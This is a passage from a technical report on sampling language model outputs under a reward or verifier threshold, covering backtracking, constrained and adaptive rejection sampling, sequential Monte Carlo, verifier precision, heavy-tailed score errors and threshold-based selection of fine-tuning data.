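1. Sample a token and have a verifier judge the text so far.
2. If the verifier accepts it, continue.
3. If the verifier rejects it, erase the last B tokens and replace them with the model's most likely tokens, one at a time.
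4. Stop backtracking after Q rejections and sample the rest normally.

Step 3 uses the most likely tokens because models make more mistakes after unusual text. This choice also moves the output further from the restricted distribution, since the replacements aren't random draws.

In the first test, a small model completed strings of nested brackets. The verifier was a single layer of weights applied to the model's internal state and trained on 792 examples. On beginnings where the model had made a mistake, ordinary sampling completed 33% of the strings correctly, and backtracking with B = 6 and Q = 4 completed 92%. On 10,000 new prompts, which were much easier on average, backtracking with B = 4 reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200. When the baseline already excluded unlikely tokens, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to 179.

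The gain was also modest when CodeLlama, a model for writing programs, wrote test cases for a Python function. Rejecting text only when the verifier gave it less than a 10% chance of being correct raised the share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. A cutoff of 50% yielded 67.6%. The lower cutoff worked better because it saved the four allowed backtracks for clear mistakes.

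*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) observes that an earlier backtracking heuristic needed several ad hoc settings for when and how often to backtrack. The paper instead draws on a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them. The walk is relevant because V, the share of continuations that succeed, is a kind of count, and a verifier only estimates it. Small errors in these estimates can accumulate if the program never backtracks. If each step distorts the odds by 10% in the same direction, a hundred steps distort them by a factor of almost 14,000.

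### Never redrawing text that has been ruled out

For some rules, a program can reject early and still sample exactly. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, do this for rules such as a programming language's grammar, where a checker can tell which next tokens would make a valid ending impossible. The program keeps a tree of beginnings that can't lead to a valid response:

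1. Draw a response from the model, avoiding everything in the tree.
2. Return the response if it is valid.
3. Whether or not it is valid, go through it token by token and add to the tree every next token that the checker rules out, including tokens the model didn't choose.
4. Subtract the probability of the new entries from all the beginnings that lead to them, and draw again.

Step 4 keeps the method exact. If most continuations of a beginning are found to be invalid, the beginning becomes less likely, whereas only blocking invalid tokens would leave its probability unchanged, as in the earlier example of the forbidden word "bad". The remaining responses all gain probability by the same factor, so the valid ones keep their relative odds.

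Suppose the model must write sums such as 1+0+1 and writes "0++". An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, rules out only text that has already failed. In Parys and colleagues' example, this removes 9% of the model's total probability, while the new method removes 63% by ruling out all the invalid neighbors. If 10% of the model's responses were valid at first, the acceptance probability would rise to 11% with the older method and 27% with the new one.

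The table shows how many draws each method needed.

| Task | Plain rejection sampling | Adaptive | Constrained adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid XML files | more than 2,000 | more than 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 distinct molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| One valid database query | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

The method helps most when the grammar allows few tokens at each position and plain sampling often fails. It helps little when mistakes can be detected only late in the text. For example, if a rule requires a particular word at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a huge number of possible beginnings. In one test with database scripts, no exact method produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 draws.

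This difficulty is greater with a threshold on a reward model's score, because a response that begins weakly can usually still get a high score. The method therefore suits format rules better than judgments of quality. It also suits repeated sampling from one prompt, since the tree starts empty for each new prompt.

### Drawing from a different distribution

A program can also make good responses more common from the start, for example by adding an instruction to the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on good responses. The distribution it then draws from is called the proposal. Let g(y) be the probability of a response under the proposal. Its importance weight is

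w(y) = π(y | x) / g(y),

which is large for responses that the proposal produces too rarely and small for those it produces too often.

Suppose only two responses, A and B, reach the threshold. The base model writes A with probability 0.0009 and B with probability 0.0001, so p = 0.001 and A should make up 90% of the accepted responses. With an added instruction, the model writes A 10% of the time and B 40%. Half of its responses now pass, but only 20% of those are A.

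The weights are 0.009 for A and 0.00025 for B. To correct the output, the program accepts A whenever it is drawn and accepts B with probability 0.00025/0.009, or 2.8%. It then accepts A on 10% of all draws and B on 1.1%, which restores the proportions of 90% and 10%. An accepted response takes 9 draws on average instead of 1,000. In general, the mean number of draws is the largest weight of any good response divided by p.

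The correction works well only if the proposal gives all the good responses enough probability. If the instruction made the model write A once in 10,000 responses, A's weight would be 9 and sampling would take 9,000 draws on average, more than with no instruction. The program also has to know the largest weight, and too low a guess distorts the output, as in quasi-rejection sampling.

Weights can also be used to estimate a rare event's probability, p, without reproducing the event exactly. The estimate is the average of w over the proposal's draws, with failures counted as 0. In the example, this is 0.1 · 0.009 + 0.4 · 0.00025 = 0.001.

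### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo combines a changed proposal with early rejection. The program writes several responses in parallel. After each segment, it weights each unfinished response by how promising it is, with a correction for the changed proposal. It then randomly selects which responses to continue, in proportion to their weights, so it copies some and drops others. If four unfinished responses have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the last gets two copies on average and each of the first two gets half a copy. With properly chosen weights, the output approaches the target distribution as the number of parallel responses grows.

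The weights can correct the distortion caused by blocking tokens. In the earlier example, nine out of ten A responses contained the word "bad", and blocking it left A responses at half of the output. The block left a tenth of the model's probability available for A responses, so each one gets a weight of 0.1, while the other responses get a weight of 1. A's share then becomes 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, the same as when sampling whole responses.

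*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) uses such weights with a sampler that redraws each token until it satisfies the rule. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the unrestricted and restricted distributions, so the sampler runs faster with models that already tend to follow the rule. Parys and colleagues compared this sampler with their own exact method on database queries. With ten parallel responses, the sampler's queries gave the right result 56.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the exact method, which needed only 1.11 draws per query.

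When the aim is a high reward, the weights need to reflect the reward a partial response is likely to earn once finished. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds an estimate of this future reward to sequential Monte Carlo. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the estimate raised accuracy by 9.1 to 15.3 percentage points for three 7-billion-parameter models. In one test, sequential Monte Carlo without the estimate reached 73% with 16 responses and did not improve with more.

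### How close the cheap methods come

PosteriorBench tests whether a method can produce rare responses efficiently and in the right proportions. It uses the rare-behavior data described earlier, for which Xun and colleagues labeled a billion responses. The responses that show a given behavior are exact samples from the distribution restricted to that behavior, so they can serve as a reference. The benchmark has 21 tasks, three for each of the seven behaviors, with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

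To pass, a new sampler must show the behavior in at least 10% of its responses, and each response may take at most twice as much compute as one from the base model. The benchmark then measures the KL divergence in both directions between the sampler's successful responses and the exact ones. The divergence from the sampler's responses to the exact ones is high if the sampler often produces responses that the base model would hardly ever write, and the reverse divergence is high if the sampler misses many responses that the base model would write.

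Xun and colleagues compared two groups of methods. Those in the first group need little compute: they use a fixed instruction, choose among instructions written by another model, or shift the base model's internal activations toward the behavior. Those in the second group involve training. The simplest collects exact samples by rejection sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. Five others, taken from earlier research, are trained mainly on their own samples as they improve. One of these five is a version of sequential Monte Carlo with a trained network that adjusts the token probabilities.

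No method came close to the reference with few model calls. The methods that used few calls hardly improved after about 100,000 calls and remained far from the reference. Fine-tuning on exact samples caught up with them after about a million calls and kept improving. Almost all the trained methods from earlier research did worse than this simple fine-tuning with the same number of calls, often because they found too few examples to learn from on the rarest tasks.

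The table shows one task, in which the model uses profanity while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". The base model does this about once in 18,000 responses.

| Method | Model calls to build the sampler | KL, reference to sampler (nats) | KL, sampler to reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best instruction found | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
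| Shifted activations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The benchmark caps each response's contribution to the third column at 50 nats, so shifting the activations got the worst possible score, and the sample shown is mostly gibberish. A divergence of 25 nats means a typical response from the sampler is about 70 billion times as likely as it should be. Fine-tuning came much closer, but for the same 3.7 million calls, plain rejection sampling would have returned about 200 exact responses. Building such a sampler is worthwhile only for someone who needs many more than 200 responses.

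Two additions that required little compute helped. A mixture of up to 16 instructions covered more of the reference than the best single instruction. Letting the original model finish a response that the sampler had started lowered the divergence in both directions.

The main tasks use a small model and responses of at most 50 tokens. On two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the low-compute methods remained far from the reference, though Xun and colleagues didn't test training on these models. All the methods did worse on two behaviors when responses were longer. The benchmark also labels each response only yes or no, whereas a reward model's score can indicate which failures came close. The results may therefore understate how well the methods would work with a threshold on a graded score.

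### When any good response will do

Botta and colleagues point out that one good sample often suffices when the goal is a mathematical proof or a working program. If the test is reliable, it doesn't matter that an instruction or a step filter favors some correct proofs over others. The operator can use whichever working method takes the least compute, without importance weights.

The proportions matter when the operator will use many responses together, as in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many varied inputs. In Parys and colleagues' XML test, the fuzzer covered about 7,985 lines of the program when it started with files from their exact method, compared with 7,115 when it started with files written with invalid tokens blocked. Proportions also matter to someone studying a rare failure. For example, a researcher may learn little about how a model comes to swear without being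 told to from samples in which it was told to use profanity.

They also matter if the score can miss something harmful. With whole responses, the mean number of draws, 1/p, limits how many times more likely a hidden harm can become. Early rejection removes that link between computation and risk. In the four-segment example, each accepted response is 10,000 times as likely as under the base model, although the program generates only as much text as ten full responses. A changed proposal without weights can exceed even the limit of 1/p. In the example with A and B, the program returns B 80% of the time, which is 8,000 times its base-model probability, while sampling whole responses would have multiplied it by 1,000.

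## Errors in the score

Errors in the score can cause bad responses to pass the threshold and good ones to fail. Threshold sampling returns the first response that passes, so the quality of its output depends on the fraction of passing responses that are good.

### How many accepted responses are good

For a pass/fail score, let p be the share of the base model's responses to a prompt that are good (elsewhere p is the share that pass). The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that a good response passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that a bad one does. A single draw is good and passes with probability p · TPR, and it is bad and passes with probability (1 − p) · FPR. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are good, is therefore

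p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

The table uses a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05.

| Share of good responses p | Precision | Mean draws | Mean draws with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 17 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 20 | 1,000 |

The same test that works well on easy prompts is nearly useless on hard ones. The mean number of draws is a poor indicator of this problem, because false positives keep it below 20 no matter how rare good responses are.

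Passing the test multiplies the odds that a response is good by TPR/FPR, which is 18 here. Reaching 90% precision at p = 0.01 would require a ratio of 891, which means an FPR of about 0.1% if the TPR is 0.9.

Rejecting good responses increases the number of draws needed. If the false positive rate is above zero, it also lowers precision, because bad responses keep passing at the same rate. For example, when 30% of responses are good and the false positive rate is 0.05, halving the true positive rate from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers precision from 89% to 79%.

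### Why more draws don't help

Draws for one prompt are independent, so a response accepted on the fiftieth draw is no more likely to be good than one accepted on the first. More draws only make it more likely that something passes. If s is the chance that one draw passes, a program with a cap of N draws returns a good response with probability

precision · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends to several models and correlated errors. At p = 0.01, the result is 7% for 10 draws, 15% for 100 and still 15% for 10,000. Yet 100 draws contain at least one good response 63% of the time.

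Drawing more responses after the first acceptance doesn't help, because a pass/fail score can't rank the responses that pass. In simulations based on programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget, and left 5% to 25% of it unused.

False positives do little harm when the cap is low and the test is strict. They lower the success rate by at most N · FPR compared with a test that accepts the same good responses and no bad ones. With a cap of ten draws and an FPR of 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

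### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests to accept or reject programs, and the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether accepted programs were correct. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

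Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. For some weak models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o with any number of draws.

Many of the errors involved cases the original tests left out. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also turned them into integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program sorted number words correctly but dropped duplicates. The incorrect programs that passed also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than correct programs did.

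A minority of tasks with poor tests caused much of the problem. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The larger suites also had faults. The researchers excluded 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the larger suite. These failures were mainly due to a fault in how the suite compared large numbers.

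They then looked for the best cap on the number of draws. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost between 0 and 8 points, and a run in which nothing passed scored 0. There was no penalty for drawing more samples. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best cap was at most 5 draws for all four models in the main comparison, and across the experiments it was often below 10. When the penalty for a false positive was high enough, it was best not to sample at all.

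A low cap on the number of draws can be best even though precision on any one task stays constant, because the tasks still unsolved after several draws are mostly hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers counted 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, where 87% of the model's programs were correct, and 42% as hard, where 13% were correct. They estimated that every correct program passed the tests, as did a quarter of the wrong ones.

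| Draw | Runs that reach it | Precision of programs accepted on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the operator should stop after two draws, because a program accepted on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm is more than about five times the good, even the first draw does more harm than good on average.

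The best cap on the number of draws varied a lot between models. False positives rose steeply with more draws for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best caps for Code Llama and Command were much higher when the penalty for a false positive was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for this difference. They used tests written by people, and tests written by a language model could reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

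### Stronger models and near misses

Iyengar found what looks like the opposite pattern in false positives on HumanEval+. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation across 17 models was 0.97.

The two results are compatible because they concern different rates. Iyengar measured the FPR, the chance that a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the chance that a passing program is wrong. A strong model's mistakes may be subtler and pass more often, but it makes fewer of them. If all correct programs pass, a model that is right 90% of the time with an FPR of 31% has a precision (the share of passing programs that are correct) of 97%, and one that is right 10% of the time with an FPR of 1.5% has a precision of 88%.

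For graded scores, part of the effect disappears when the operator resets the threshold for each model. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When he set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true under only 9. This is one more reason to recalibrate the threshold after changing the base model.

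### Better verifiers

Increasing TPR/FPR raises precision. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first's, requiring responses to pass both raises the ratio from 18 to 324. At p = 0.01, precision then rises from 15% to 77%, and the mean number of draws rises from 17 to 95.

Adding similar judges helps much less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was correct. A majority of nine such calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4%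 of wrong ones, so its approval raised the odds slightly less.

On GPQA, by contrast, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 with 64. Repeated judging raises precision only if it increases the acceptance of good responses by a larger factor than the acceptance of bad ones.

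The best verifier can also differ between tasks. Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, chose correct answers on MATH-500 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, its rate was about 43%, below a single judge's 46% to 49%.

Several other papers try to improve verifiers or reduce the computation they need. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions, then ranks the rest. It proves, for a simple case with two equally likely answers, that best-of-N is more accurate when the verifier catches more wrong answers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) recommends verifiers that give each solution a single number over ones that write out their reasoning, because they are more efficient at realistic budgets. Using them leaves more computation for draws, but false positives still impose a limit.

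*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) examines models that judge their own solutions. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, two existing methods stopped improving on programming problems as they used more compute. On competition mathematics, a large gap remained between the solutions the model chose and the best ones available. A method called SCORPIO, which compares randomly paired solutions, raised the highest accuracy on one mathematics set by 8 percentage points over an earlier method. Better use of the verifier can therefore raise the limit on accuracy, but it hasn't removed it.

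### Graded scores

A threshold turns a graded score into a pass/fail test. Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. Precision depends on TPR/FPR, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the threshold's point on the curve.

A higher threshold doesn't always raise the ratio of TPR to FPR. Suppose raising the threshold lowers the TPR from 0.9 to 0.1 and the FPR from 0.05 to 0.01. The ratio then falls from 18 to 10. At p = 0.3, precision falls from 89% to 81%, and the mean number of draws rises from 3.3 to 27.

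*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N on each problem. Rejection sampling is more accurate for the same amount of computation, but the two methods approach the same accuracy as computation grows without limit. The paper also proves that results at high budgets generally can't be predicted from results at low ones. This is probably because very strict selection depends on the highest scores, which a small sample rarely contains.

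If quality is also graded, one can treat the score as true quality plus an error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response's expected quality is then half its score. Accepting the top 10% of scores gives a mean quality of 1.24, and accepting the top 1% gives 1.88. A score without error would give 1.75 and 2.67. The errors reduce the gain from selection, but raising the threshold still improves mean quality.

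### Heavy-tailed errors

That conclusion depends on large errors being very rare. An error has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Suppose half the base model's responses have a quality of +1 and half have −1, so the average is 0. The table shows the mean quality of accepted responses for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t ≥ 1.

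| Share accepted | Normal error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a loose threshold works well, but a strict one selects responses hardly better than unfiltered ones. Researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

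A response of quality v passes if its error is at least τ − v. With a normal error and τ = 3, a good response needs an error of 2 and a bad one needs an error of 4, so the good response is about 700 times as likely to pass. With the heavy-tailed error and τ = 100, the required errors are 99 and 101, and the good response is only 4% more likely to pass. In this case, almost every response that passes, passes because of a huge error, and huge errors are about equally common among good and bad responses.

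The argument has three conditions:

- The error is independent of quality.
- The error's tail is so heavy that moving a high threshold by a fixed amount hardly changes the chance of exceeding it.
- Quality has a much lighter tail, so exceptionally good responses account for few of the highest scores.

When all three hold, the mean quality of accepted responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If quality's tail is as heavy as the error's, some of the highest scores belong to excellent responses, so selection keeps part of its benefit. If large errors are more common among bad responses, mean quality can fall below the base model's average. A score with an upper limit, such as a probability, can't have an infinite tail, but a strict threshold still fails if most responses near that limit are bad.

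This failure can occur even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a program returns an unfiltered response 90% of the time and otherwise samples until the heavy-tailed score reaches τ = 100. The mean score rises from 2 to about 22, but mean quality rises by only 0.002. The KL divergence is below 1 nat, so a penalty on it would hardly offset the gain in score.

### How errors limit any selection method

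Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what selection can achieve when one knows only the average size of the errors. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the score over the base model's responses to a prompt. For a given selection method, let C be the average of the density ratio over the selected responses. The mean absolute error among those responses is then at most

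ε · √C.

With a threshold, every accepted response has the same ratio, so C is 1 divided by the share accepted. If quality and score both range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.32 when the top 10% of responses are accepted. When only the top 1% are accepted, the limit is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

C also measures how well the base model covers good responses. If 4% of the base model's answers are correct, C is 25 for an ideal method that returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. This ideal is harder to match using an imperfect score when correct answers are rarer. Huang and colleagues prove that, for C of at least 16, every method has cases in which it falls short of such an ideal by at least a quarter of ε√C. With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.125, however many responses the method draws.

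Their upper limit on the shortfall for best-of-N has two parts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first is C/N, which falls as N increases because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second is ε√N, which grows because more draws also include more responses with large errors in their scores. With ε = 0.01, the second part is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000. Best-of-N can therefore improve at first and then get worse as N increases.

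Even with the best N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, so the two differ by a factor of 10 before the other factors are included. Best-of-N comes close to the lower limit when the ideal method's largest density ratio, not just its average, is small.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the lower limit up to a constant factor. InferenceTimePessimism maximizes the mean score minus a penalty of β(C − 1)/2, where β sets the strength of the penalty. It works as follows:

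1. Draw and score N responses.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of max(0, r − λ) over these responses equals β.
3. Draw responses again and accept each with probability max(0, (r − λ)/(R_max − λ)), where R_max is the highest possible score.
4. If N draws pass without an acceptance, return one more draw from the base model.

The rule never accepts a response that scores below λ. Above λ, the acceptance probability rises linearly with the score, reaching 1 at the highest possible score. A very high score therefore gives less of an advantage than under the exponential rule described earlier.

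In the earlier example, summaries score 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With β = 0.5, λ is also 0.5. The program rejects every summary that scores 0, accepts a summary that scores 1 with probability 0.2 and one that scores 2 with probability 0.6, and accepts every summary that scores 3. It makes 5 draws on average in step 3, and the accepted summaries have a mean score of 1.95.

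A threshold of 2 also takes 5 draws and gives a mean score of 2.25, which is higher than InferenceTimePessimism's. But the limit on the mean error is also higher, at 2.24ε compared with 1.70ε, because C is 5 for the threshold and 2.9 for InferenceTimePessimism.

Best-of-N uses N to set both the amount of computation and the strictness of selection. InferenceTimePessimism sets strictness through β, so a larger N only improves the estimate of λ and lowers the chance that a run accepts nothing. The best β is about ε/√C, and the number of draws needed is about R_max/β times a logarithmic factor. If ε is 0.02, C is 25 and R_max is 1, then β is 0.004 and the method needs several hundred draws or more. The exponential rule can need a number of draws that grows exponentially with R_max/β.

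The guarantee is a lower bound on performance that doesn't fall as N grows. Accuracy can still decline with N if it starts above the bound. Operators usually don't know ε or C, so they have to choose β using labeled examples.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, drawing 20,000 responses per prompt and resampling from them. With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-N's accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) rose and then fell as N grew, while the score of the responses it selected kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy kept rising. The table shows, for N = 8,192, the percentage change in accuracy compared with unfiltered responses from Phi-3-Mini.

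| Reward model | Best-of-N, GSM8K | Pessimism, GSM8K | Best-of-N, MATH | Pessimism, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations, counting a third set of tasks, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers also gave it an advantage by using the best β for each case but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. They suspect that the gap was small because answers were either right or wrong. The largest and average density ratios are then equal for the ideal method, which returns only correct answers, and best-of-N can do nearly as well when these ratios are equal.

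Another approach changes the reward model instead of the acceptance rule. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-N selects, relative to a reference model's responses, while still predicting human comparisons well. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N with the new scores won 39.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 32.0%. The experiment didn't include a threshold, but selection by threshold should also improve if the training removes large overestimates.

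### A larger budget with a fixed threshold

For a given prompt, a fixed threshold is equally strict however many draws are allowed, whereas best-of-N becomes stricter as N grows. In the heavy-tailed example, a threshold that accepts the top 10% gives a mean quality of 0.52 whether the limit is 100 draws or a million.

This protection disappears if the operator uses the extra budget to raise the threshold. Raising it from the top 10% to the top 0.1% lowers mean quality from 0.52 to 0.06. An operator who sets the threshold by the cost of a draw will raise it whenever computation gets cheaper. The fair cap balances cost against the measured score, so a heavy-tailed error makes further draws look more valuable than they are.

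Raising the cap on the number of samples can also lower average quality, even if the threshold stays the same. If the program returns nothing when it reaches the cap, a higher cap adds responses to harder prompts, where precision is lower. If it returns the highest-scoring response instead, a higher cap makes selection stricter until nearly every run ends with an acceptance. A fixed threshold is also stricter on some prompts than on others, so it may be safe for one prompt and too strict for another.

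A threshold can also be too strict for the number of attempts available. Iyengar tested this with an agent that repairs software and a language model that estimates the probability that each repair is correct. With one attempt per problem, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. Iyengar got the best results without a threshold for one attempt, with a loose threshold for two, and with a stricter threshold for four or more.

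With two or more attempts, choosing the highest-scoring repair beat every threshold tested. Each method used all its attempts, so the comparison didn't measure how many attempts the thresholds could save by stopping early. Still, the result shows that the highest scores can be more reliable than the average passing score, and that errors in the score don't always make strict selection worse.

### Checking accepted responses independently

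The score can't reveal this failure, because accepted responses score higher by construction whenever the threshold rises. An operator needs a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, a larger set of hidden tests or a score built from different data:

1. From stored sequences of scored draws, like those used for calibration, find the response that threshold sampling would return at several thresholds, such as those that accept the top 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% for each prompt.
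2. Measure the quality of these responses with the independent check.
3. Compare the change in measured quality with the change in score.

If quality stops rising while the score continues to rise, a stricter threshold requires more samples without improving the responses. If quality falls, the threshold is too high. The operator should look at easy and hard prompts separately, because an improvement on one group can hide a decline on the other.

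Small declines take many labels to detect. If precision falls from 89% at one threshold to 80% at a stricter one, the operator needs about 250 labeled responses at each threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After choosing a threshold, the operator can use conformal calibration on fresh labels to get a guaranteed error rate.

The check can be slow or expensive because it applies only to accepted responses. If one draw in 20 passes, the operator needs one check for every 20 draws. It is more important that the check's errors differ from the score's. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they couldn't have seen the false positives if they had used the same tests for selection and evaluation. A second language model may be a poor check on the first, given how many wrong answers got past at least six of Iyengar's eight judges.

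The check can be wrong too. In the toxicity study by Welbl and colleagues, most of the texts that the second classifier still flagged after strong filtering were false alarms. People should therefore read some of the accepted responses on which the score and the check disagree. If the operator later adds the check to the acceptance rule, the check's errors also affect which responses pass, so evaluating the new rule requires another independent check.

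## Selecting training data with a threshold

Threshold sampling discards draws every time someone uses the model. A developer can instead pay that cost once, by fine-tuning the model on responses that reached the threshold so that it writes more of them unaided. One round of this has four steps:

1. Draw several responses from the current model to each of many prompts.
2. Score them.
3. Keep some of them.
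4. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses as if people had written them.

The developer can then start again with the new model.

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the kept responses. If the developer draws equally often for every prompt and keeps everything that reaches τ, then with enough draws this amounts to minimizing

Σ p(x) · KL(π_τ(· | x) ‖ M(· | x)),

where M is the model in training and the sum runs over the prompts. The target for each prompt is therefore the output distribution of threshold sampling. But each prompt counts in proportion to its acceptance probability p, which favors easy prompts.

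Fitting the restricted distribution perfectly would raise p to 1. Suppose, more realistically, that the fine-tuned model writes like the restricted distribution a fifth of the time and like the base model otherwise. If p was 0.1, it becomes 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28, and the mean number of draws per accepted response falls from 10 to about 3.6. If 2.5% of the base model's responses reached a stricter threshold, 7% of the new model's would, so the second round would find almost three times as many such responses with the same number of draws.

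### Three ways to keep responses

A developer can keep every response that reaches a threshold, the best response to each prompt, or the highest-scoring prompt-response pairs overall. The table applies all three rules to an example from Lambert, which has four responses to each of five prompts. Lambert compares the last two rules, and this report adds the threshold of 0.6.

| Prompt | Scores | Threshold of 0.6 | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
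|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| D | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| Kept | 20 scored | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Only the threshold lets the size of the training set vary with the scores. If every score were 0.1 higher, the threshold would keep 12 responses instead of 8, while the other two rules would keep the same five. Taking the best response to each prompt represents every prompt equally, but like best-of-N, it always keeps a response, however low the score. With a pass/fail test, the model is therefore trained on a wrong answer whenever no response to a prompt passes, unless the developer adds a threshold.

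Taking the top five responses overall is the same as setting a threshold after seeing the scores, in this case any value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. Both rules compare scores across prompts, so prompt E might have no selected responses only because the reward model gives low scores to responses to that kind of prompt.

Lambert suggests comparing each selection rule with a control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen responses. If the selected responses don't train a better model than the random ones, selecting by score isn't helping on those prompts.

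### Rising thresholds in ReST

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a threshold that rises during training. They tested the method on machine translation, scoring each translation with a reward model called Metric X. The outer loop, Grow, samples translations from the current model and adds them to the original human ones. The inner loop, Improve, keeps the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the model on them. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, reusing the same samples and raising the threshold each time.

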